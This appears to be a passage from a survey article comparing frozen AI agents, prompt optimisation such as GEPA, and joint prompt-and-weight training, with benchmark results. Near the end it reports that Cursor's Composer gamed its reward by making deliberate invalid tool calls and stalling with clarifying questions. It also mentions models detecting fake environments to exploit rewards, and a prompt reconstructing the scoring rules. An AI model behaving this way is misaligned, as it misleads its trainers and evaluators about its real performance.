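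Ta and colleagues report that o3-mini, used as a reviewer, fixed 36.8% of errors and spoiled 11.7% of correct answers, a ratio of about 3 to 1. Those rates can't describe the whole test, because if o3-mini had spoiled 11.7% of all correct answers, accuracy could not have exceeded 88.3%, and they report over 91% in the same experiment. The ratio is probably safer for ranking reviewers (GPT-4o's was 2.7 to 1 with the same prompt) than for estimating how much one would help.

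Review also made single calls 6.2 times slower on average and whole conversations 2.4 times slower. That delay may be acceptable where mistakes are serious. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tested compliance with banking rules, found some support for using reviewers. Averaged over four models, a harness with a reviewer handled 92.1% of cases correctly, the best of five harnesses; the worst handled 87.3%. For one of the models, the choice of harness made no detectable difference.

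### Extra attempts

Developers can also spend more on a frozen model by running it several times and keeping the best attempt. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts and solved 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts. A perfect verifier, meaning a program or model that always recognises a good attempt, would therefore add 12.6 points. Three attempts with GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about $0.57, roughly half the price of one with Astra, excluding the verifier.

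Real verifiers capture only part of this. Ta and colleagues also had GPT-4o choose among five candidate responses at each step. The success rate on τ²-Bench was 47.3% with one prompt, slightly below the unaided rate, and 52.5% with another. Even ShellBench's own grader, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave conflicting pass/fail verdicts on six of 40 unchanged submissions when it judged them repeatedly. Software tests are more consistent, which is one reason extra attempts suit coding.

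### Is the model or the harness more important?

Several experiments from 2026 separate the effect of the model from that of the harness by running the same models in several harnesses. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on software repairs, then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the hard tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same agent. Switching the model changed 26%.

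Studies that compare scores also find larger differences between models. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long professional tasks, and *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) tested them on research tasks. The table gives the spread in points when one part stays fixed and the other varies. The ShellBench figures are medians.

| Test | Different models, same harness | Different harnesses, same model |
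|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues, 11 models | 45.7 | 6.2 |
| Koc and colleagues, best five models | 15.2 | 9.9 |
| Sun and colleagues | 16.8 | 4.9 |
| *Act As a Real Researcher* | 15 to 24 | 2 to 3 |

The size of the model effect depends on which models are in the test. Across 11 models of very different quality, Koc and colleagues attribute 95.7% of the variation in ShellBench scores to the model and 0.36% to the harness. Among the best five, the shares are 65.6% and 16.5%. (Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, one of the harnesses, but a finding that harnesses hardly differ does little to promote it.)

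Some results suggest that a frozen model's score depends heavily on its harness, the software that connects it to tools. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 scored 57% in OpenHands and 30% in PI, while GPT-6 Astra scored 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. The gap for Claude is 17 tasks, which is hard to attribute to chance. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of office work in several languages, reports 92.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 in its best harness and 69.8% in its worst. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that such gaps are often larger than the two to four points that papers present as progress in models.

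No harness is much better for every model, but a model can do very badly in a harness that handles its typical mistakes poorly, which helps reconcile these findings. Liu and Han found that OpenCode trailed by eight to nine points with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had hit a length limit, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, across 52,168 runs, the ranking of harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark. The vendor's own harness isn't a safe default either. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra never got its best score in Codex.

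The frozen approach therefore gets most of its advantage from the ability to switch models, and much less from harness design. A developer who switches should still test the new model with the harness. The harness has a clearer effect on token use. On *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a set of software tasks, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

The experiments probably understate what a developer can gain at work, because they mostly compare finished, general-purpose harnesses. They don't measure the effect of explaining a company's undocumented software to a model that has never seen it.

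### Who did the training?

One objection to this case is that frozen agents may do well because laboratories trained them on millions of rollouts, which would make their success evidence for interactive training. Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly use interactive environments to train planning, tool use and recovery from errors into the weights.

This is largely right as an account of where the skill came from, and it refutes the claim that good prompts make such training unnecessary. But a company choosing an agent can already rent such models for cents or dollars per task, and has to decide whether to train further. Let R be the score of the best agent it can rent, T the score of the best model it can train, measured before that further training, and g the gain from the training. On accuracy alone, training is worthwhile only if T + g is greater than R.

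The required gain, g, varies a lot between tasks. On ShellBench, it would have to be about 23 points. On TUA-Bench, a set of general terminal tasks, Li and colleagues' best scores were 68.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 64.4% for Kimi K3, an open model. A gain of five points would therefore put Kimi K3 ahead. Reinforcement learning alone added 3.6 points to the already strong model in *Qwen-CUA*, while Composer 2's whole training programme added 25 points on Cursor's own tasks.

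R also keeps rising, as the AutomationBench scores show, and a company that trains a model has to beat the models available when it finishes. T rises too, because open models improve. The company can reuse its tasks and tests on a newer open model, so it mainly loses the cost of the training run.

The reply is weakest for companies with unusual internal software, because general progress could help them much less. These companies would also have to measure R on their own tasks, since no public benchmark includes those tasks.

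## The case for frozen weights with learned context

A company with unusual internal software can instead leave the model's weights unchanged and rely on learned context. A language model reads the record of each attempt and identifies what went wrong, and the system adds the lesson to the prompt or a store of notes. Reflexion used this method in 2023, and many later systems also check that a lesson helps before keeping it.

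The main argument for learning through context with frozen weights is that written feedback carries more information than a score. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out that a compiler may print a detailed error message, which ordinary reinforcement learning reduces to a reward of 0.

### Why a diagnosis might teach more than a score

Suppose the agent in the Maui errand sends Alice's $110 to somebody from the gym. Under a pass-or-fail reward, the attempt scores 0, as it would for a wrong amount or a missing payment. A written diagnosis could include one sentence instructing the agent to match the phone number on the message to the Venmo account before it pays, which could prevent the mistake on the next attempt.

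Information theory limits what the score can add. If the agent succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, but only about 0.14 bits when p is 2%, because nearly every attempt fails and the result is rarely a surprise. A score that counts how many of seven tests passed carries at most 3 bits. A paragraph of text can carry far more.

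However, a diagnosis can be wrong or repeat information the model already has. Reinforcement learning also uses the whole rollout, not just its score, but it needs many rollouts to identify which tokens lowered the score.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a program that improves prompts while the weights stay fixed. One of its tests uses the HotpotQA questions. The system searches Wikipedia with the original question, summarises the results, writes a second search query and then answers. Each of these model calls has its own prompt, and GEPA revises one prompt at a time. Agrawal and colleagues gave it 150 training questions and 300 validation questions. Each round has four steps:

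1. Pick a version of the system and run it on three training questions.
2. Record what the model read, reasoned and wrote, along with the score and any comments from the evaluator. On HotpotQA, the comments name the relevant documents that the system has not yet found.
3. Show a language model the current prompt and this record, and ask it for a better prompt that includes any specialised facts and any strategy that should work on other questions.
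4. Run the new version on the same three questions. If the average score rises, keep the new version and score it on all the validation questions. Otherwise, discard it.

When the budget of rollouts runs out, GEPA returns the version with the highest average validation score.

The choice in the first step matters more than it might seem. Take three versions and four validation tasks, with made-up scores:

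| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

GEPA chooses which version to revise from those with the top score on at least one task, leaving out any version if another does at least as well on every task and better on some. That rules out C, which never beats A. A leads on three tasks and B on one, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. If it always revised the version with the best average, it would pick A every time and ignore whatever B's prompt gets right about task 4. On four benchmarks with the open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule led to an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best version.

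In the starting prompt, the only instruction for the second HotpotQA search was to produce a query from the question and the summary. The prompt that GEPA generated for GPT-4.1 Mini is much longer. It instructs the model to search for what is still missing instead of rephrasing the original question, which the first search already used. It also suggests looking in the summary for a related or broader subject. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region, such as the Madeira archipelago in 2011. If the summary describes a song and the question asks about its album, the model should search for the album.

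A careful developer might have written much of this at the start, so part of GEPA's measured gain probably comes from having a proper prompt at all. Ta and colleagues used GEPA on their best reviewer's prompt, which people had already refined by hand. This added 1.5 points of accuracy when a suitable tool existed and 2.8 when none did, and made the prompt about 4.5 times longer. These gains are much smaller than those from a one-line starting prompt, though Ta and colleagues' test left less room for improvement.

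### GEPA against GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, on Qwen3 8B:

| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across several articles) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding the evidence for a claim) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (obeying exact rules about the output) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
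| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private details) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every benchmark. GEPA used most of its much smaller rollout budget for validation, and needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to find its best prompts. These counts exclude calls to the model that writes the prompts, but running GEPA on all six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini still cost only $86.

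GEPA leads GRPO by about six points on average, but more than 90% of that lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four benchmarks, the lead averages less than one point. GRPO won on AIME-2025 by six points, or nine answers out of 150 (30 problems, each attempted five times). Perhaps skill at competition mathematics is harder to write down than a good search method.

### Was it a fair test of training?

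HotpotQA and HoVer are also the benchmarks with the most informative feedback. In both, GEPA's prompt-writing model is given the names of the correct documents that the searches missed, whereas GRPO receives only a score. On PUPA, where GEPA led by five points, the feedback only breaks the score into answer quality and privacy. This pattern fits the idea that systems learn more from text than from scores. But GEPA and GRPO differ both in the feedback they use and in whether they change prompts or weights, so the experiment can't show that changing prompts works better than changing weights.

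Weights can learn from text too. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, have a model attempt a task, then show the same model the feedback and measure how this changes the probability of each token in the attempt. In one example, a user asks for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and then adds that n should not be included. With that feedback in its context, the model should give a lower probability to the "+ 1" that made the function include n. For a token x_t that the model wrote, the advantage is

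A_t = log p(x_t | task, feedback, earlier tokens) − log p(x_t | task, earlier tokens)

Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect have an advantage near zero, so training changes the faulty part of the answer and mostly leaves the rest alone. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with GRPO. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a similar way to train a model until it no longer needs the feedback. The richness of text is therefore a good reason to use text feedback, but it doesn't by itself favour frozen weights.

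The GRPO results in Agrawal and colleagues' comparison also look weak. GRPO gained one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 rollouts, and under four points on average across the comparison. Search-R1 training gained 14 points on HotpotQA with the smaller Qwen3-4B, although that model controlled its own searches and started from a lower score. Hübotter and colleagues carefully tuned GRPO on Qwen3-8B, the same model Agrawal and colleagues used, and its score rose by an average of 21 points across four sets of science questions and one of tool calls. That average uses the best score within five hours of training, which overstates the gain slightly.

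The two papers used different tasks, so this doesn't show what a tuned GRPO would score on HotpotQA. Agrawal and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, in their main runs. They ruled it out as the explanation for the gap by training all the weights on a two-search version of HoVer, which left a similar gap. Running a well-tuned GRPO on all six of their benchmarks would be more informative.

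Most of these tasks are also short. The mathematics benchmarks take a single model call, and in HotpotQA the software sets the order of searching, summarising and answering. The model never decides whether to search again or how to recover from a failed payment, so this comparison is only indirect evidence about agents.

### Does the diagnosis do the work?

GEPA's prompts could improve because a model understood the failures, or because GEPA tried many prompts and kept the ones that scored well. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested an older family of methods in which a model also criticises its answers and edits the prompt. They put wrong answers in the feedback, so the model was explaining mistakes that might not exist. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three sets of hard questions, this didn't significantly reduce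 accuracy. They think the gains mostly came from general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough to fit the length limit. Their main runs had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so they could easily have missed a small one.

Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, kept the search procedure almost the same and varied the examples given to the model that writes prompts. The starting prompt averaged 45.9% across five datasets. The average rose to 50.4% when the model received no examples and the search only tested its suggestions, to 49.6% with a random mix of successes and failures, and to 53.9% with failures alone. Rewriting without examples therefore achieved more than half of the best strategy's gain. The advantage of showing failures came mainly from one mathematics benchmark, where accuracy rose from 34% to 68%, and on a set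 of science questions the same strategy lowered accuracy by three points. The study ran only one search per strategy on each dataset, so the smaller differences could be noise.

These results weaken the argument from information, at least for self-contained questions. They weaken it less for agents, because a trace from an unfamiliar program can contain an undocumented rule that rewording the instructions would not reveal. For example, if a payment app rejects amounts without two decimal places, an agent can learn this from the error message.

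The result also depends on which model writes the prompt. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) used GRPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts for a second model, and rewarded it according to how well the second model performed. The second model scored 51.6% on a set of puzzles with these prompts, against 44.8% with prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol. RLPE beat GEPA on two of three benchmarks but lost on the third, a block-stacking test, by 46.6% to 50.8%. Training took 12,800 prompts, each tested on ten questions. Interactive training can therefore improve the prompt writing that learned context depends on, even when the model doing the task stays frozen.

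### Libraries of experience

A prompt that gains a paragraph after every failure soon becomes unwieldy. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *FLEX*, put the lessons in a library instead, and retrieve only the relevant ones for each task. During learning, a frozen model makes many attempts at each training problem. A critic compares the attempts with the correct answer and writes down what worked or failed, and another model merges these notes into the library. The aim is to find the library L that maximises

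J(L) = average over tasks of the score of model(task, notes retrieved from L)

This is the same kind of objective as in reinforcement learning, except that the library changes and the weights don't.

With the library, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 40% to 63%, the equivalent of solving 19 of the 30 problems instead of 12. Accuracy rose from 20% to 30% on working out how to make a molecule from simpler ones, and the score on predicting the effects of changes to proteins rose from 46% to 60%. Learning and evaluation together cost less than $100 per agent. All three tasks have known correct answers for the critic to use, which many companies won't have for their own work.

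While *FLEX* mostly concerns answering questions, *EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent that plays text adventure games. The agent types commands for up to 110 steps, and a single mistake can make the game unwinnable. After each game, a second model reads the transcript and rewrites the agent's instructions, settings and rules for using its memory. The memory records commands that raised the score and loops that made no progress. The agent then plays the same game again. The system chooses between the old and new versions of the agent by each one's average score plus a bonus, which is larger for versions it has tried less often. If a new version does badly, the system can return to the old one.

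Over a series of games, this agent scored 57% higher than one trained by online reinforcement learning and 38% higher than the best method that changed only the prompt. It was also the only one to win any of the games outright. But every game restarts from the same position, so the memory can become almost a walkthrough. The reinforcement learning agent also had only one new game before each update, far fewer than training normally uses. The result is good evidence for learned context when an agent can make only a few attempts, but weak evidence about what happens after thousands.

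Because these lessons are text, a developer can also give them to another model. Cai and colleagues passed libraries between agents. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to develop prompts with Qwen3 8B, then gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1 Mini, whose average score rose from 53.0 to 62.0. Running GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised the score to 65.2, so the transferred prompts achieved about three-quarters of that gain. The ability to reuse lessons is a considerable advantage over trained weights for a developer who expects to switch to a better model within months.

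### When better prompts don't help

Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, found that GEPA improved single agents on all five tasks, which supports the original results, but when several agents worked together, the effect ranged from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 16. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, report that 49% of 72 optimisation runs with Claude Haiku scored below the starting prompt, although all six methods helped on one of the four tasks. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) links failures to particular combinations of edit and task, so developers might be able to predict some of them.

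Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, argue that a prompt can correct a model's misunderstandings of the format or instructions, but can't supply knowledge the model lacks. On hard science questions, GEPA tried 28 prompt revisions with the reasoning model qwen3.8-flash and accepted none. On AIME, the model already solved all 60 problems, so it had no room to improve. There was no significant gain on business tasks, though those tests had only 20 examples. With GPT-6, GEPA raised the score on a financial task by a reported 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, although two of the scores Yang and Li give differ by 0.19. They attribute about 0.035 of the gain to the prompt reconstructing the scoring rules from the feedback, which is a mild form of reward gaming.

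Their claim about knowledge needs a qualification, because a prompt can supply facts if the feedback contains them. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write low-level programs for an AMD chip, and used the compiler errors to look up passages in the technical manual. GPT-4o alone averaged 4.25% of the chip's possible vector performance. With one prompt from GEPA, and without access to the manual while working, it averaged 26.85%. GEPA had developed that prompt on the same programming tasks, so the figure doesn't show how well it would work on others. But a company's undocumented software is a similar case, because the model lacks facts that somebody can write down.

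Prompts can also become too specific to the tasks that produced them. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) ran GEPA on a GPT-5.5 agent that does hard command-line tasks. The pass rate on the tasks used for optimization rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. When they added new tasks, the optimized agent passed 54.5% of the combined set, slightly below the original agent's 56.8%. Its prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, with named lessons for individual tasks. A second round of optimization that included the new tasks raised the pass rate to 72.7% and lengthened the prompt to 195 lines.

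The scores alone are weak evidence of harm. The percentages are consistent with 22 tasks attempted twice each, which would mean the original agent led by only one attempt. The task-specific lessons in the prompt are stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues' company offers a rival optimiser, which rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. It scored 72.7% on the combined set before a second round. A developer could add the same check to GEPA.

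Even a prompt rewrite that improves accuracy can break a requirement that nobody measured. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) tested three optimisers on questions that need several documents. The new prompts led the model to reason at length before answering, even though they still contained a format instruction. Under a tight output limit, 14% to 47% of responses ran out of space before giving an answer. With more space, the same prompts produced more accurate answers than the originals. An agent that passes its output straight to another program would need a test for such failures.

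More searching doesn't always help either. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), GEPA was restarted from its own finished prompts with 16,100 more calls on HotpotQA and 9,510 on HoVer, and its scores did not improve significantly. A different search method scored seven to eight points higher, so better prompts existed that GEPA had not found.

Some skills may be impossible to teach with any reasonable prompt. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) used GEPA to improve Qwen3-8B at tic-tac-toe, and the model became stronger but more predictable. In 200 games against a simple opponent, the number of distinct games fell from 96 to 6. The model also still played well below a stronger reference player, and the paper concludes that closing this gap requires changing the weights. One failed prompt search doesn't prove that, but it is a reason to try optimizing both the prompt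 and the weights, as *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) does by alternating GEPA with reinforcement learning.

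## The case for training weights and context together

*Learning, Fast and Slow* proposes combining better prompts with trained weights, keeping what is specific to a task in text and training what is general into the weights. For example, if a payment app rejects amounts without two decimal places, that rule belongs in text, where a developer can delete it when the app changes. Checking a result before acting on it is useful in every app, so it is worth training into the weights.

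Reinforcement learning alone has to store both kinds of lesson in the weights. An update that teaches the model a fact about Venmo might also change how it writes code. Enough such updates could erase old skills or make new ones harder to learn. If the details of the task are stored as text, the weights should need to change less.

### Alternating between prompts and weights

The method, Fast-Slow Training, is named after the prompts, which can change quickly, and the weights, which change slowly. It uses GEPA for the prompts and a relative of GRPO for the weights. (Agrawal, the first author of the GEPA paper, is also one of the three lead authors here.) It looks for weights θ and a set of prompts Φ that maximise

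J(θ, Φ) = average reward over tasks, prompts in Φ and rollouts

Each cycle has four steps:

1. Collect the problems for the next six weight updates, with 32 problems per update.
2. Run GEPA on some of those problems. The current model attempts them, and GPT-5.2 edits the prompts from the previous cycle. Keep four or eight prompts that do well on different problems.
3. Have the model attempt each problem eight times, with the attempts split equally among the prompts.
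4. Compare all eight scores for a problem and update the weights. After six updates, start a new cycle.

Comparing scores across prompts gives the model more to learn from. If two attempts at prompt A both succeed and two attempts at prompt B both fail, comparing scores only within each prompt makes every advantage 0. Across all four attempts, the leave-one-out advantages are 0.67 for the successes and −0.67 for the failures. The benefit is uncertain in practice, since the model trained with the wider comparison scored 1.4 points higher on one task and 0.7 points lower on another.

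Prompts can also help training when the model never succeeds on its own. On an artificial path-finding puzzle, a 4-billion-parameter model solved none of 50 problems in 16 attempts each, and with reinforcement learning alone its reward stayed near zero for about 250 updates. With Fast-Slow Training, GPT-5.2 could read where each path went wrong. The model solved a handful of problems using the first few rounds of prompts, which gave the weight updates something to reinforce, and the reward began to rise after about 50 updates.

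### Faster learning and higher ceilings

The main experiments used 8-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks. In CodeIO, the model predicts the output of a Python function. In HoVer-hard, it reads a claim and a summary of search results, then writes one more search query to find the missing evidence. The third task is mathematics.

| Task | Updates needed to match reinforcement learning's best score | Rollouts needed | Fitted ceiling, reinforcement learning alone | Fitted ceiling, Fast-Slow Training |
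|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 3.0 times fewer | 51% fewer | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Math | 1.4 times fewer | 16% fewer | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| HoVer-hard | 3.0 times fewer | 51% fewer | 17.3% | 25.0% |

The saving in rollouts is smaller than the saving in updates because GEPA needs rollouts of its own. Each update also takes longer. On CodeIO, an update took 329 seconds instead of 163, so matching reinforcement learning took only about a third less time overall.

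The ceilings are extrapolations. The team fitted this curve to each model's scores during training:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is accuracy after an amount of training C, R₀ is the starting accuracy, M is the amount of training that achieves half the total gain, and B controls the curve's steepness. As C grows, R approaches the ceiling A. If the curve is still rising, a small change in the last few scores can change the estimate of A a lot.

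Fast-Slow Training's lead in measured scores is about two to three points, roughly half its lead in fitted ceilings. In another comparison on HoVer-hard, the best version trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 19.7%, above its fitted ceiling of 17.3%, and the best version from Fast-Slow Training scored 22.9%. On CodeIO, after 1,100 updates, reinforcement learning alone scored 41.4% and Fast-Slow Training scored 43.7%.

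A developer could also try the two methods in sequence. Running GEPA once and then training with the resulting prompt did no better than training alone, but running GEPA after training worked better. On HoVer-hard, it raised accuracy from 16.4% to 19.3%. Fast-Slow Training reached 21.2%, or about four more correct answers on the 221 test problems. On CodeIO, running GEPA after training achieved about a quarter of Fast-Slow Training's advantage.

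### How far the weights move

To measure how much training has changed a model, *Learning, Fast and Slow* uses KL divergence. The trained model writes some text, and for each token the developer compares the probability that the trained model gave it with the probability that the starting model gives it:

KL = average of [ log p_trained(x_t | h_t) − log p_start(x_t | h_t) ]

Here x_t is the token at position t and h_t is everything before it. The result is 0 if the two models always assign the same probabilities. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to choose either of two tokens. The KL divergence is 0.02 if training shifts the probabilities to 60% and 40%, and 0.37 if it shifts them to 90% and 10%.

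At the same accuracy, models from Fast-Slow Training had moved up to 70% less from their starting models than those trained with reinforcement learning alone. There was no reduction on mathematics, perhaps because the starting model used there followed instructions poorly and so gained little from prompts. On medical questions, one small model moved about two-thirds less, while another moved only 17% less.

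Part of this reduction is almost inevitable, because the prompt supplies some of the accuracy and leaves the weights less to learn. Without its prompt, the CodeIO model from Fast-Slow Training scored 25.1%, compared with 38.1% for reinforcement learning alone. Less drift would be more valuable if it preserved other abilities, but the two methods scored about the same on tasks outside the training set.

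The weights and prompts also come to depend on each other. When the team gave the HoVer-hard model a prompt written for the starting model, accuracy fell from 21.2% to 17.9%. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) describes the same problem in enterprise tasks, where a harness tuned to one model can stop fitting after a weight update, and recommends weight updates that preserve the fit. Developers who adopt joint training may lose some of the freedom to switch models that makes frozen agents attractive.

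### Learning a second task

Training on one task can leave a model less able to learn the next, which researchers call loss of plasticity. To test for this, the team trained one model on mathematics with reinforcement learning alone and another with Fast-Slow Training, then gave both 400 updates of ordinary reinforcement learning on HoVer-hard. The first model's score fell to about 0% within 40 updates and stayed there. The Fast-Slow Training model learned the new task about as well as a model with no earlier training.

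The effect was much smaller when physics came first. Both models learned HoVer-hard, finishing at 19.9% and 24.2%. After mathematics, a brief early breakdown may have become permanent because group comparisons provide no training signal once every attempt fails.

A longer test casts doubt on drift as the explanation. *Learning, Fast and Slow* also reports training on HoVer, CodeIO and physics in turn, with 200 updates for each. The final CodeIO scores were:

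| Method | CodeIO score |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 20.4% |
| With a small penalty on KL divergence | 20.2% |
| With some problems from earlier tasks mixed in | 19.1% |
| With one GEPA run at the start of each task | 34.2% |
| Fast-Slow Training | 40.6% |

If drift had caused the stall, the penalty should have helped, though a stronger penalty might have done more. Most of the improvement came from having a prompt suited to the new task. All five methods preserved HoVer performance about equally well, so the test doesn't show that Fast-Slow Training reduces forgetting. When the team reversed the order of the tasks, reinforcement learning alone did slightly better on HoVer, which now came last, but worse on average.

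### Should the text stay?

*P²O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses evolved prompts only as a temporary aid. GEPA finds prompts that help with problems the model solves at most once in six attempts. The model is then trained to produce the successful answers without the prompt, leaving out tokens whose probability depends too heavily on the prompt. With a 4-billion-parameter model and a matched number of rollouts, *P²O* averaged 63.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 54.9% for GRPO.

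This avoids processing a long prompt on every call. It also suits mathematics, where the methods don't go out of date. *Learning, Fast and Slow* reports a similar attempt to copy the prompt's effect into the weights without any reward, but its performance on HoVer levelled off well below the full method's. The two experiments differ in too many ways to settle whether the prompt text should eventually be removed.

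Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, keep the text, partly because people can correct it. Some of the mathematical rules their system discovered were slightly wrong, and the paper shows how to fix them. With a 120-billion-parameter model, their method also raised accuracy on a search task from 44.2% with reinforcement learning alone to 48.6%. The test had only 64 questions, so the gain is about three questions.

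### Tests on agents that act over many steps

The framework in *Learning, Fast and Slow* allows for changes to tools and whole harnesses, but the experiments change only prompts and weights. None of the three main tasks requires the model to act, read the result and act again, so evidence about agents has to come from other methods that train weights and context together.

The most detailed test is in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026). It used the retail and airline conversations in τ²-bench, where the agent has to follow a written policy. The agent, a small open model called Gemma 4 12B, read the policy from separate documents, one for each kind of request.

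In each of two rounds, the agent attempted a new batch of generated tasks. The original model then read the failed conversations and added rules to the documents, and GRPO trained the weights with those rules in the context. The system tested both the rules and the new weights before keeping them. It never trained on the official test tasks, for which the scores were:

| System | Retail, one attempt | Retail, all four attempts | Airline, one attempt | Airline, all four attempts |
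|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 72.6% | 48.2% | 56.0% | 38.0% |
| New rules, original weights | 77.4% | 48.2% | 68.5% | 48.0% |
| Trained weights, no new rules | 78.3% | 54.4% | 62.5% | 52.0% |
| Both | 85.1% | 66.7% | 75.5% | 60.0% |

The airline results show the proposed division of labour. When the rules were split into documents, the baggage allowance formula ended up only in the one about new bookings, so an agent changing an existing booking often never saw it. The system found this fault and copied the formula into the right document. GRPO then trained the model with the formula in its context, so the model never had to memorise it. Without the new rules, the trained model still failed all 28 baggage conversations in which it skipped the booking document.

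Repairing that fault also inflates the airline gain. Against a fairer baseline, an agent with the whole policy in its prompt that scored 67.5% on single attempts, the improvement is 8 points rather than 19.5. The row for trained weights shows a jointly trained system with its rules removed, and a system trained from the start with reinforcement learning alone might have scored higher.

Qi, He and colleagues (2026) include that missing comparison in *VACE*. At Huawei, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on office workflows from AutomationBench, alternating reinforcement learning with edits to the harness. On 71 held-out tasks, the average share of credit rose from 50.3% to 61.6% with harness edits alone, 66.1% with reinforcement learning alone and 75.2% with both. On questions about documents, the combined method scored 6.4 points higher than reinforcement learning alone.

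Much of that lead depended on testing each edit before keeping it. Of 44 proposed edits, 17 lowered the score on a separate set of tasks. When the system kept every edit, the AutomationBench result fell to 68.3%, only about two points above reinforcement learning alone. Qi and colleagues evaluated each trained agent three times but don't report repeated training runs, so random variation in training could account for some of the differences.

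Other experiments are less favourable. In *CoTrace* (2026), a study of agents that work in a terminal, training the weights added to the benefit of harness changes in one case but not in another. In *Beyond Weight Updates*, Chen (2026) found that the gains overlap. On 200 software repairs, training the weights added 21 points and improving the harness added 17, but doing both added 30, less than the 38 expected if the gains were separate. Chen worked alone, and an independent replication would help. Even so, some overlap is likely wherever a written rule and a trained habit can prevent the same mistake.

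### Learning after release

A joint method could in principle keep running while people use the agent. Zhang and Ren's team designed its system to learn from a company's own customer conversations, but tested it on generated tasks with known correct outcomes. A round took about 84 hours and cost $260 to $360. A company would also have to supply the correct outcome for each real conversation, which might cost more than the computing.

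Cursor already updates a released model, Composer, from real use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, and updates the weights. If the new version passes a set of tests, including CursorBench, Cursor releases it. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version being updated.

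Training on real use has an advantage over training in simulated environments, because people are much harder to simulate than computers. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect a fake environment and try tricks to earn a better reward.

The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 with live users. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Still, whether users keep an edit reflects what customers want more closely than a benchmark score does.

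Live learning also led to reward gaming. Cursor originally discarded attempts with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid a bad score by making an invalid call on tasks it would probably fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since the reward didn't penalise code it hadn't written. In response, Cursor counted invalid calls as failures and changed the reward for edits.

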